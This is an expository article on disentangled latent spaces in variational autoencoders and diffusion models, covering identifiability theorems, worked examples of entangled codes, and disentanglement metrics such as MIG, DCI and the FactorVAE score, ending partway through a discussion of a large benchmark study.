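# Disentangled and controllable latent spaces in variational autoencoders and diffusion models: what geometric separation of semantic features does and does not establish

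## Latent spaces and what can be claimed of them

A generative model is a neural network that learns from examples, such as photographs, and then produces new examples of the same kind. The model represents each example as a vector of numbers, and the space of these vectors is its latent space. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced one type of generative model, the variational autoencoder. Another type, the diffusion model, has since become a central method of generative modelling. Researchers working on both have tried to arrange the latent space so that each meaningful feature of the data, such as a smile or the size of an object, is represented separately. A user could then change the part of the vector that represents the smile and get the same face with a different expression.

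Such a feature is called a factor of variation, a property that differs between data points, such as shape, colour or position. The aim of representing each factor separately owes much to *Representation Learning* by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012). They argued that an image comes from light sources, object shapes and surface materials that interact in complicated ways, and that a model should use large amounts of unlabelled data to separate these factors. They contrasted this goal with the older one of learning invariant features, which discard whatever is irrelevant to a task. Since nobody knows beforehand which factors a later task will need, they preferred to separate as many as possible and discard little. They acknowledged that they had no training objective that would do this. Later attempts usually started from the variational autoencoder.

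### The variational autoencoder

In an ordinary autoencoder, an encoder network compresses an input x into a short vector z, and a decoder network rebuilds x from z. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) points out that nothing in this training gives the latent space any order, so a vector picked at random usually decodes to nonsense.

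A variational autoencoder encodes each input as a probability distribution over latent vectors instead of a single vector. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent coordinate, which together define a Gaussian distribution q(z|x). The model draws z from this distribution and decodes it. The designer also fixes a prior p(z), normally a standard Gaussian, from which a user later draws vectors to decode into new data.

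Ideally, training would maximise the probability p(x) that the model assigns to the data. That requires an integral over every possible z, which is out of reach when the decoder is a neural network. Kingma and Welling therefore maximised a quantity that can never exceed log p(x), the evidence lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term on the right is the reconstruction term. It is high when vectors drawn from the cloud for x decode to something close to x. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, it reduces to the negative squared error, up to scale and a constant. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. For Gaussians it has a closed form, ½ Σ(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), summed over the latent coordinates, so it penalizes every coordinate whose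 mean differs from zero or whose standard deviation differs from one. Kingma and Welling wrote the random draw as z = μ + σ·ε, with ε standard Gaussian noise, so that gradients could pass through it. In their experiments, one draw per data point was enough with batches of 100.

The reconstruction and KL terms conflict. Suppose the encoder places two quite different faces in overlapping clouds. For a vector in the overlap, a Gaussian decoder's best output is the average of the inputs that might have produced it, and Lai and colleagues attribute the well-known blurriness of VAEs to this averaging. Reconstruction thus improves when visibly different inputs lie apart. The KL term penalizes this separation because, averaged over the data, it equals the information that z carries about x plus the mismatch between the overall distribution of latent vectors and the prior. We should therefore expect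 some geometric separation in any autoencoder that reconstructs well, so a plot in which cats and dogs form two clouds is weak evidence that the model has anything like an axis for species.

The bound can also be high when the latent vector z carries no information about the input. If the decoder is flexible enough to model the data without z, training can settle on an encoder that outputs the prior for every input. Changing z then has no effect on the output.

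### The diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, took a training image x₀ and mixed it with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

αₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t runs from 1 to 1,000. At the last step of their schedule, the image is at about 0.006 of its original strength and the noise is at full strength. This half of the process has no trainable parameters, so Lai and colleagues describe a diffusion model as a relative of the variational autoencoder with a fixed encoder.

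All the learning goes into the way back. The network receives a noisy image xₜ and the step number t, and predicts the noise ε; training reduces the squared error of that prediction over random images, steps and noise draws. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and applies the following rule 1,000 times:

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ · ε̂ / √(1 − αₜ)) / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ · n

Here ε̂ is the network's prediction, βₜ is the small variance of the noise added at step t of the forward process, and n is fresh noise of size σₜ, which the sampler omits at the last step. Each pass subtracts a small fraction of the predicted noise, scales the result up slightly and adds the fresh noise. At the noisiest steps βₜ is about 0.02, so each pass subtracts about 0.02 times the predicted noise and adds fresh noise of size about 0.14.

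Predicting noise amounts to learning the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density of the noisy data. The score gives the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest, and dividing ε̂ by −√(1 − αₜ) gives an estimate of it. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) treats the noising as a continuous process and uses an older mathematical result to show that reversing it requires only the score at each noise level. The paper also derives a deterministic way to reverse the process, an ordinary differential equation that yields the same distribution of images at every noise level without adding fresh noise.

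### Four candidates for the latent space of a diffusion model

The latent vector in a variational autoencoder is clearly defined, but a diffusion model has several candidates, and results about one do not carry over to another.

Whether a diffusion model's starting noise works as a latent vector depends on the sampler. In the random procedure of Ho and colleagues, the fully noised image differs from pure noise by about 0.00001 bits per dimension, or about 0.03 bits in total for a 32 by 32 colour image, so the noise carries almost no information about the picture. With the deterministic equation of Song and colleagues, each image corresponds to exactly one noise vector and can be recovered from it, which lets a user blend two images by blending their noise. Song and colleagues call this encoding uniquely identifiable because, with enough data and a good enough network, the data distribution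 alone determines it. This property applies to the encoding as a whole. The noise vector has as many entries as the image has pixel values, and the argument does not link any individual entry to a feature such as a smile.

A second candidate lies inside the denoising network, which is usually a U-Net. A U-Net shrinks the image through successive layers to a narrow middle and then expands it again, with skip connections that carry detail directly from the shrinking half to the expanding half. Researchers call the activations at the narrow middle, collected over all denoising steps, h-space. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) showed that these activations don't specify the whole image, since exchanging them between two faces swapped the gender but not the background.

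Designers can also add a latent code by training an image encoder together with the diffusion model and giving the denoiser the encoder's vector as an extra input. Haas and colleagues cite one such system, DiffusionAE, which could alter age, gender and smile in real photographs but required a modified architecture.

The last candidate is the compressed grid that many image models use to save computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) describes this method, called latent diffusion. An autoencoder first compresses the image to a smaller grid of numbers, shrinking each side by a power of two, and the diffusion runs on that grid. With a factor of 8, an image 512 pixels wide becomes a grid 64 cells wide. The survey *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) stresses that the two parts train in sequence and that the autoencoder is independent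 of the denoiser. Any order in the grid therefore comes from training for faithful compression, which does not require one coordinate per factor. The model also has starting noise and U-Net activations, so "the latent space of the model" can mean any of the three.

### Separated, decodable, disentangled

Classes are separated when a simple boundary in the latent space divides their latent vectors. A factor is decodable when a separate classifier, usually a small one called a probe, can predict it from the latent vector. A representation is disentangled when each factor has its own coordinate or group of coordinates, and changing a factor changes only those. A space can have the first two properties without the third, even with only two factors.

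Let a be 1 if a face is smiling and −1 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the face is wearing glasses and −1 otherwise. Suppose a model stores a + b and a − b.

| Face | a | b | z₁ = a + b | z₂ = a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, glasses | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Smile, no glasses | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| No smile, glasses | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| No smile, no glasses | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The four kinds of face form distinct clusters at the corners of a square rotated by 45 degrees. A linear classifier can recover both factors without error, since z₁ + z₂ = 2a and z₁ − z₂ = 2b. If all four kinds are equally common, the two coordinates are also uncorrelated. But neither coordinate corresponds to anything a person would name. Someone who sees only z₁ can guess the smile correctly 75 per cent of the time, and the glasses equally often. Lowering z₁ from 2 to −2 removes the smile and the glasses together,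 and stopping halfway, at zero, gives a vector that matches no face in the data.

The example also shows that whether a code counts as disentangled can depend on how the term is defined. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) calls a representation disentangled if a simple transformation, such as a linear one, can predict the factors from it, ideally using only a few of its elements. The sum-and-difference code fully meets the basic requirement but not the ideal, because predicting each factor takes every coordinate. Bengio and colleagues listed the clustering of classes and the existence of multiple independent factors as separate assumptions about the world, so evidence for clusters supports only the first.

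Up to scale, the mixed code is the ideal code turned by 45 degrees and mirrored. If a and b were independent standard Gaussians, the turned coordinates would be too, and a decoder could undo the turn in its first layer. The prior and the reconstructions would then be identical for both codes, so the data could not favour either, and a model could learn the mixed one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) proved a general form of this obstacle in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. It holds unless one makes assumptions about both the model and the data.

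Most variational autoencoders build in one such assumption almost by accident. Their encoders spread each cloud independently along each coordinate (a "diagonal" covariance), which designers chose to reduce computation. In *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, Allen (2026) analyses the case of a linear decoder. If the clouds can tilt freely, the latent axes can lie at any angle to the independent components of the data. With a diagonal covariance, the axes align with those components up to order and sign, provided the components contribute different amounts of variance. For nonlinear decoders, Allen derives only a tendency towards this alignment, on average over the latent vectors, and not a guarantee.

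The field still has no generally accepted formal definition of disentanglement, as Locatello and colleagues noted, although it has many numerical scores for it. They summarize the common intuition as the idea that changing one factor in the world should change one part of the representation. Allen starts from the representation, where varying one coordinate should change one aspect of the generated sample, and makes this precise by requiring the distribution of generated data to split into independent one-dimensional parts, one per coordinate. In the linear case, these parts are the principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Statistics alone cannot establish whether a principal component of a set of face photographs is a "smile".

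### Four claims

Papers on latent spaces tend to move quickly from showing neat clusters to discussing control and understanding. At least four separate claims are involved, each with its own test.

- The feature is decodable: a probe predicts it from the latent vector, on data the probe has not seen.
- The feature allows localised control: changing part of the latent vector changes that feature of the output and leaves the other features as they were.
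- The feature composes: the model gives correct output for combinations of factor values that were absent from training.
- The model uses the feature: its internal representation affects the model's output in the way the feature should.

A feature can be decodable without being controllable. In the sum-and-difference code, a probe recovers the smile perfectly, but changing either coordinate alone never changes only the smile. Adding 2 to both coordinates turns a frown into a smile and leaves the glasses on, so a clean edit exists along a diagonal, but finding it normally requires labels. The probe's weights do not always give the direction of the clean edit. If the code is instead z₁ = a + b and z₂ = b, the probe for the smile computes z₁ − z₂. Moving the vector along the probe's weights raises z₁ and lowers z₂, which makes the glasses fade as the smile appears. The clean edit raises z₁ and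 leaves z₂ unchanged. Control may also be missing altogether, as when an encoder stores a hat in a coordinate that has zero weight in the decoder.

Localised control also does not guarantee that features can be combined correctly. Suppose a model has the ideal code, z₁ = a and z₂ = b, where a is 1 for a smile and −1 for none, and b is the same for glasses. Its training set has no smiling faces with glasses, and its decoder outputs the correct image plus c·(1 + a)(1 + b), where c is a fixed pattern of pixels. The added term is zero for all three combinations in the training set, so the training error gives no information about c. The decoder can correctly add a smile to any face without glasses, or glasses to any face without a smile, but when both are requested it outputs the correct image plus 4c. The architecture or training procedure may keep c close to zero in real networks, but only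 a test on the missing combination can show whether it does.

A model can combine features correctly without using the latent vector that encodes them, and this is easiest to see in text. Suppose a model receives two premises and writes a conclusion, and a probe can identify the rule of inference from its latent vector. The model gives correct conclusions even for pairings of rule and topic that were absent from its training data. If its decoder also has access to the premises, it may be computing the conclusion from them without using the vector. An intervention, which is a deliberate change to an internal vector, can test this by replacing the vector with one that encodes a different rule and running the decoder again. If the conclusion stays the same, the vector played no part in the inference, even though the rule was decodable from it and the model composed correctly.

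## What theory proves about recovering factors

The sum-and-difference code mixes two factors, yet can fit the data as well as the factors themselves. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that such mixtures exist whenever the factors are independent. If a latent vector z has a probability density and two or more independent coordinates, there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

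### A proof by rotation

The simplest case has two independent standard Gaussian factors, z₁ and z₂. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives:

w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The density of z is exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)/2π, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation preserves distances and areas, so w has the same density, and w₁ and w₂ are independent too. For example, z = (2, 0) becomes w = (1.41, 1.41). Both points are at distance 2 from the origin, where the density is about 0.022. Raising z₁ from 2 to 3 moves w to (2.12, 2.12), so changing one factor changes both coordinates of w.

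A decoder can undo the rotation in its first layer, as with the sum-and-difference code, so z and w explain the images equally well. A method that finds z would therefore be wrong if w₁ and w₂ were the real factors. The same is true for any rotation angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees, so rotations alone give infinitely many alternatives to z.

Most other distributions change under rotation. For example, rotating a uniform distribution over a square by 45 degrees makes it uniform over a diamond whose corners lie outside the square. The general proof therefore converts each coordinate to the standard Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotates the result, and converts back. On the unit square, the point (0.9, 0.5) has the Gaussian values (1.28, 0), which rotate to (0.91, 0.91) and convert back to (0.82, 0.82). The transformed points are again uniform over the square, but each new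 coordinate depends on both old ones.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with infinitely many images. With that much data, simple supervised methods such as nearest-neighbour classification do find the right answer. Work on nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which aims to recover independent signals from a nonlinear mixture, had reached similar conclusions in 1999.

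A sufficiently flexible probe can still recover each factor from w, because f is one-to-one and w therefore contains all the information in z. The theorem also does not imply that training will end in a mixed code. Training can still favour the true factors if the model is biased towards some of the equally good solutions and that bias happens to suit the data. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to find out how often this happens.

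### Correlated factors

Foot length and body height are separate features of a person, but tall people tend to have long feet. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, studied how such correlations affect a model whose fixed prior treats the latent coordinates as independent. Their Proposition 1 assumes that some smooth map with a smooth inverse turns the true distribution of the factors into the model's prior. Under this assumption, the model can match the data perfectly if and only if its representation is entangled.

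A disentangled model would have one coordinate for height and another for foot length. Because its prior draws the two independently, it would generate far too many tall people with tiny feet and assign too little probability to more typical people. The resulting loss in average log-likelihood is the KL divergence from the true distribution of the factors to the one the model implies. If height and foot length were Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8, this loss would be at least −½ log(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.51 nats per image. An entangled model can avoid it by using the coordinates (h + l)/√3.6 and (h − l)/√0.4, which are independent standard Gaussians when height h and foot length l are both scaled to mean zero and variance one. The first coordinate is overall size, and the second is height relative to foot length.

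This is worse than with independent factors, where a disentangled model at least does as well as entangled ones. Träuble and colleagues suggest that likelihood-based methods may be biased against disentanglement when the data are correlated. An axis for overall size is sensible for someone who only wants more pictures of the same population. Separate axes matter to a user who wants to change one feature alone, or to apply the model to another age group where the correlation is different.

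A prior that could learn the correlation would remove the penalty. But *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) notes that a flexible prior can adapt to any mixing of the factors, so the true factors and a mixture again fit the data equally well.

### Labels that change the distribution

Getting past these results requires observing more or assuming more, so that the factors become identifiable. Factors are identifiable when the data and the assumptions determine them up to harmless changes. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) treats reordering the coordinates and transforming each coordinate separately as harmless. A model may put glasses before smiles, or store the cube of a smile's intensity, and still have recovered both factors.

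Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, obtained identifiability from an extra observed variable u, such as a class label or a time index. In their model, the identifiable VAE, the prior depends on u, and the latent coordinates are independent once u is fixed.

The rotation example shows why this helps. Suppose z₁ and z₂ both have variance 1 under one label, while under another label z₁ has variance 4 and z₂ still has variance 1. The rotated coordinates are independent under the first label but have a correlation of 0.6 under the second, so a model whose coordinates must be independent under every label cannot use them. If the second label only shifts the mean, from (0, 0) to (3, 0), the rotated mean moves to (2.12, 2.12) but the rotated coordinates stay independent, so the independence requirement does not rule out the rotation. Khemakhem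 and colleagues prove that this exception holds for Gaussian factors.

The full theorem assumes that the data are f(z) plus independent noise and that f never maps two latent vectors to the same output. It also assumes that, given u, each coordinate of z follows an exponential-family distribution, a broad class that includes the Gaussian, and that u controls k of the distribution's parameters. With n coordinates, there must be nk + 1 values of u whose parameters differ in sufficiently varied ways. For example, five Gaussian factors whose means and variances both change would need 11 values.

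Under these assumptions and a mild condition on the noise, any two models that fit the data perfectly have latent coordinates that agree up to a linear mixing of certain functions of those coordinates (z and z² for a Gaussian whose mean and variance both vary). Under further smoothness conditions, the coordinates agree up to reordering and a separate transformation of each one, provided that k is at least 2 or u changes only the variance of a Gaussian.

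In a simulation with five artificial sources and 40 label values, the identifiable VAE's coordinates had a mean correlation above 0.95 with the true sources, while an ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover them. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists the ideal conditions the guarantee requires: infinite data, an infinitely flexible model, an encoder family that contains the true distribution of z given x, and training that reaches the global optimum. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew a claim that the theorem covers discrete observations after finding an error in the proof, so the guarantee does not extend to text treated as a sequence of discrete words.

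The variable u does not have to describe any factor. In the simulation, it was just the number of a time segment. So under the theorem the coordinates are separate but unlabeled, and someone still has to look at the outputs to find out which one controls the smile.

### Pairs of examples

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* that labels for a factor guarantee less than many researchers had assumed. They split disentanglement into two properties. A latent coordinate is consistent with a factor such as size if the size of the generated object never changes while the coordinate is fixed. It is restricted to size if changing the coordinate alone changes nothing except size.

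Any one of three kinds of supervision provably guarantees consistency: labels for the factor, pairs of images known to share its value, or, for a factor with an order, comparisons showing which of two images has more of it. None of them guarantees restrictiveness. For example, suppose objects vary in size and hue, with hue uniform around the colour wheel and independent of size. A generator could use the size label correctly but also shift the hue by 10 degrees for every unit of size. The labelled images would still have exactly the right distribution, because hue would remain uniform at each size, but a user who enlarged an object would also change its colour.

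Supervising the remaining factors as well guarantees restrictiveness. Shu and colleagues prove that if every coordinate is consistent with its own factor, every coordinate is also restricted to it. Training on pairs in which only one known factor changes guarantees restrictiveness directly. These results allow correlated factors, but they assume that an image determines all its factors and that the model reproduces the distribution of the labelled or paired data exactly. Across 864 trained models, consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated even though the supervision did not guarantee this. Shu and colleagues therefore attribute the correlation to the networks' own biases, and they suspect that it had led others to credit the labels.

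All this requires someone to know which factor the supervision concerns. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) drops that requirement and uses pairs such as two nearby frames from a film of a robot arm, in which some joints have moved and others have not. Its theorem requires knowing only k, the number of factors that differ within each pair, which must be the same for all pairs.

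The points z = (2, 0) and z = (3, 0) differ in one factor, but their rotated versions differ in both coordinates. A model that must represent each pair's difference as a change in exactly one coordinate therefore cannot use the rotated code. The general proof requires that the factors be independent and follow the same continuous distribution, and that the map from factors to images be smooth and smoothly invertible. For every factor, there must also be a positive probability that it is the only factor held fixed in both of two randomly chosen pairs. Two joints that always move and stop together would violate this condition, and a model could not tell them apart however many such pairs it was trained on.

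Given unlimited pairs, every model that meets these constraints and matches the distribution of the pairs recovers the factors up to order and a separate transformation of each coordinate. The practical training methods depart from the theorem because they train on finite data, optimise a bound instead of the likelihood and have to estimate k.

### Structure in the decoder

Another option is to leave the images unlabelled and restrict the decoder. Each column of the decoder's Jacobian matrix lists how fast every pixel changes as one latent coordinate increases. Two columns are orthogonal if the products of their corresponding entries sum to zero. A researcher might reasonably expect separate features to have orthogonal columns, since moving an object and enlarging it, for example, change the picture in different ways.

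Allen proved that disentanglement, in the sense of independent one-dimensional parts, is equivalent to two conditions on the decoder. The columns of its Jacobian must be orthogonal, and the length of each column, which measures how strongly its coordinate affects the image, may depend only on that coordinate. If the true generator and the learned decoder both meet these conditions and produce the same distribution from Gaussian factors, the decoder recovers the independent parts up to order and sign. The theorem does not cover cases with certain ties between directions.

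The condition on lengths is strict. For a disc with slightly soft edges, the pixel changes caused by moving it and by enlarging it are orthogonal. But moving a large disc changes more pixels than moving a small one, so the effect of position depends on size. By Allen's definition, a model with one coordinate for size and others for position would not be disentangled, although most users would be happy with it.

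Allen's theorem also has a different target from Locatello and colleagues' theorem, so the two are compatible. It is about recovering the independent components of the image distribution rather than the factors that generated the images. For example, two lamps might vary independently in brightness, each following a Gaussian with unit variance. Lamp A lights only the left half of a wall, and lamp B lights both halves equally. A linear VAE with diagonal covariances that fits these images perfectly learns their principal components. Up to sign, one unit along its first axis raises lamp A by 0.53 and lamp B by 0.85, and one unit along its second axis lowers A by 0.85 and raises B by 0.53. Allen counts this as successful identification because these are the independent components of the image distribution, which contains no information about the original axes. Someone who wanted one latent variable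 for each lamp would consider it a failure.

In a nonlinear VAE, diagonal covariances encourage Allen's conditions but do not guarantee them. They favour decoders for which a sum of two terms is diagonal on average over the encoder's distribution for each input. One term comes from the Jacobian, and the other from second derivatives and the reconstruction error. Allen's conditions roughly require each term to be diagonal separately and at every point. Allen suggests that this gap may explain why disentanglement in VAEs is so inconsistent.

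Simon and colleagues include orthogonality in their definition of a factor, which would exclude the two lamps. Allen notes, citing earlier work, that orthogonal columns are not sufficient in general, so Simon and colleagues also rule out effects that belong to several factors only jointly. They then prove that independent factors are identifiable without labels if at most one is Gaussian.

Simon and colleagues' result is consistent with Allen's, at least in the linear case, even though all of Allen's factors are Gaussian. Two Gaussian factors that affect the image equally strongly can be mixed by a rotation without changing the distribution of images, so the data can't distinguish the original factors from the mixed ones. Simon and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only one Gaussian factor, and Allen avoids it by requiring the factors to differ in strength.

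Simon and colleagues extend their result to dependent factors, provided that every combination of factor values can occur. They illustrate this with the position of a ball on a field. Distance and angle from the centre describe the position as well as two Cartesian coordinates do, and both descriptions have orthogonal columns. On a rectangular field, the largest distances are possible only towards the corners, whereas the Cartesian coordinates can occur in any combination, so only the Cartesian description meets the condition. The result would also allow height and foot length to be correlated, as long as every combination was possible, even a rare one such as a tall person with tiny feet.

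Simon and colleagues' result is better described as an example of the explicit assumptions about both the data and the model that Locatello and colleagues asked for, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to the impossibility claims. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, go further in the same direction. They consider several criteria for how factors act on the observations, such as sparse effects, and make no assumption about how the factors are distributed. They identify groups of coordinates, so factors within a group may remain mixed.

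### Diffusion models

Theory for diffusion models is more recent and so far guarantees less. *Can Diffusion Models Disentangle?* (Wang, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) studies data that combine unobserved content with an observed style. In a speech recording, for example, the words are the content and the speaker is the style. The denoising network receives the style and a learned code, and training penalizes the code for carrying more than a set amount of information about the recording. Because the network already has the style, the code's limited capacity can be used for the content.

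The theorem assumes that content and style are independent, that the recording determines both, and that the score functions are sufficiently smooth. Under these conditions, it bounds the information that the code contains about the style by a multiple of a small number ε. The limit on how much information the code can hold has to be close to the amount in the true content, which a practitioner would rarely know. The result separates one block of features from another but doesn't give each factor its own coordinate.

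Even when the code is perfectly independent of style, changing the style can change the content. For example, if two speakers each say "yes" and "no" equally often, a code could be 1 when speaker A says "yes" or speaker B says "no", and 0 otherwise. This code contains no information about the speaker, and together with the speaker it determines the word. But changing the speaker from A to B while keeping the code turns "yes" into "no". Wang and colleagues call this content distortion. They prove that training on altered copies, which keep the content but have a nearly independent style, can remove it. It also doesn't arise in a linear model where content and style occupy orthogonal subspaces.

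*Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) adds a separate encoder to a frozen, pretrained diffusion model. Using timing or known control signals, the encoder learns to map the model's internal representation of each video frame to new coordinates. The paper proves that these coordinates match the true state of the scene up to reordering and a separate transformation of each coordinate. The argument is close to the one for the identifiable VAE, with the control signals in the role of u. It requires only that the diffusion model preserve all the information about the state. The result applies to the added encoder's coordinates and does not imply that the diffusion model's own activations have separate axes.

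### Factors and computation

When one of these theorems applies to every factor and the decoder is one-to-one, it also establishes localised control, meaning that changing one coordinate changes only one factor, at least for combinations of factors that the data distribution covers. It does not establish how the network computes with the coordinates. Khemakhem and colleagues make this distinction in their notation, where the parameters that the theorem identifies are functions and the network's weights have a separate symbol.

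The theorems treat two decoders as the same model if they give the same image for every latent vector, even if their layers compute it differently. One decoder might process its identified coordinates for smiles and glasses separately in every layer, while another might rotate them by 45 degrees in its first layer and undo the rotation in its last. An intervention on the middle layers could change the smile through a single unit in the first decoder, but would have to change two units together in the second. The theorems also don't cover other networks that receive the latent vector, and a classifier trained on it could ignore the smile coordinate.

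## Benchmarks with known factors

The impossibility theorem leaves open whether real networks tend to learn the true factors. Testing this requires images with known factors, so most benchmarks consist of computer-generated images or photographs taken under fully controlled conditions. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) uses three common ones. dSprites has 737,280 black-and-white images of a shape that varies in outline, size, orientation and position. Shapes3D has 480,000 images of an object in a room, which vary in the colours of the object, floor and wall, the object's shape and size, and the viewing angle (azimuth). MPI3D has 103,680 images of an object at the end of a robot arm. In the unsupervised setting, a model trains on the images alone, and researchers use the factor values only afterwards, to score its latent space.

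### What the training objectives penalize

Higgins and colleagues proposed β-VAE in 2017. It changes the variational autoencoder's objective by a single number, β:

E_q[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

With β = 1 this is the ordinary variational autoencoder. Averaged over the data, the KL term is the information I(x; z) plus the mismatch between the overall distribution of latent vectors, q(z), and the prior. The mismatch itself has two parts, so the whole term is:

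I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

Here q(zⱼ) is the distribution of one coordinate. The middle term is the total correlation, which is zero only when the coordinates are independent. The final sum measures how far each coordinate's distribution is from a standard Gaussian.

β-VAE multiplies all three, so it also makes information more expensive. Suppose half the faces in a data set wear glasses. Storing this takes at least one bit per image, or 0.69 nats, and with β = 4 it lowers the objective by at least 2.8. If knowing about the glasses improves log p(x|z) by only 2 nats on average, the model does better to forget them. Strong regularization can therefore remove a factor from the latent space altogether.

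Kim and Mnih argued that penalizing information is neither necessary nor desirable for disentanglement. Their FactorVAE (2018) keeps the ordinary objective and adds a penalty on the total correlation alone:

E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − γ · KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ))

Nobody can compute the total correlation exactly for a large data set. FactorVAE estimates it from the output of a second network, which is trained to distinguish real latent vectors from shuffled ones whose coordinates come from different images. β-TCVAE, introduced in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), penalizes the same quantity but estimates it directly from each batch of training images.

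This penalty favours the ideal code, which stores the smile a and the glasses b separately, over the sum-and-difference code. Each coordinate of the sum-and-difference code takes the values 2, 0 and −2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The pair has an entropy of only 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit, compared with zero for the ideal code. But independence is a weaker property than having each coordinate follow one factor. The total correlation is also zero for a code that stores a and the product ab, which is 1 when a face has both features or neither, and for any rotation of independent standard Gaussian factors.

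### Three ways to score a latent space

The mutual information gap (MIG) measures, for each factor, how much more the best coordinate reveals about it than the second-best:

MIG = average over factors f of [I(z_best; f) − I(z_second; f)] / H(f)

H(f) is the entropy of the factor, so the score runs from 0 to 1. In the sum-and-difference code, z₁ = 2 or −2 shows whether the face is smiling, and z₁ = 0 does not. These two cases are equally common, so z₁ carries 0.5 bits about a. By symmetry, z₂ also carries 0.5 bits about a, and each coordinate carries 0.5 bits about b. The gap is therefore zero for both factors, although a linear classifier that reads both coordinates always predicts each factor correctly.

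DCI gives separate scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The evaluator trains a predictor for each factor, usually an ensemble of decision trees, and records how much each prediction relies on each coordinate. A coordinate's disentanglement is 1 minus the entropy of its importance across the factors, with the entropy scaled to a maximum of 1. This score is 1 if the coordinate helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall disentanglement score is an average over coordinates, weighted by their importance. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor, using the importance of each coordinate in predicting it, and is high when each factor's prediction relies on a single coordinate. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

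*Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) describes the FactorVAE score, for which the evaluator holds one factor constant across a batch of images and lets the others vary. The model encodes the batch, and the evaluator finds the latent coordinate that varies least relative to its usual spread. A simple classifier then uses that coordinate's index to guess which factor was constant, and the score is the share of correct guesses. With two factors, random guessing gives a score of 0.5.

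The table gives scores for five ways of storing a and b, assuming the four kinds of face are equally common and data are unlimited. "DCI" is the disentanglement score.

| Coordinates | MIG | DCI | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a + b, a − b | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a, a, b | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2a + b, random noise | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a, b, ab | 1 | 1 | 1 |

MIG gives a perfect score to a code that packs both features into one coordinate, because no other coordinate carries information about either feature. It gives a lower score to a code whose only flaw is storing the smile twice. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) accordingly classifies MIG as a measure of compactness, meaning one coordinate per factor, and the FactorVAE score as a measure of modularity, meaning one factor per coordinate. All three scores are perfect in the last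 row, even though changing the smile there changes two coordinates.

These calculations measure how the encoder represents images with known factors, and they don't use the decoder. A high score shows that the factors can be predicted from particular coordinates, but checking whether moving a coordinate changes only one thing in the picture requires looking at the decoder's output.

All three scores remain in use. *GDLAM* (2026), for example, applies MIG and DCI to a model of robot actions.

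### The study of more than 14,000 models

Locatello and colleagues compared β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE with three related methods. AnnealedVAE gradually increases the amount of information the latent vector can hold during training, and the two versions of DIP-VAE push the covariance matrix of the latent vectors towards the identity matrix. They trained every method with six regularization strengths and 50 random seeds on eight data sets, for a total of 14,400 models. A random seed determines the random parts of training, such as the initial weights. All the models had the same convolutional architecture and ten latent coordinates. Three of the data sets were harder versions of dSprites, including one with patches of Munch's *The Scream* as backgrounds.

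The penalties mostly had their intended effect on latent vectors sampled from the encoder's distributions, whose coordinates were nearly uncorrelated. However, users of these models normally take the mean of each distribution as the representation, and in many models the means were much more correlated than the samples. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, stronger regularization even increased the dependence between the means. Sampling noise can hide correlation between the means. If two means each have variance 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, adding independent noise of variance 0.9 to each reduces the correlation to 0.09. The penalty is then close to zero, although the means are as dependent as before.

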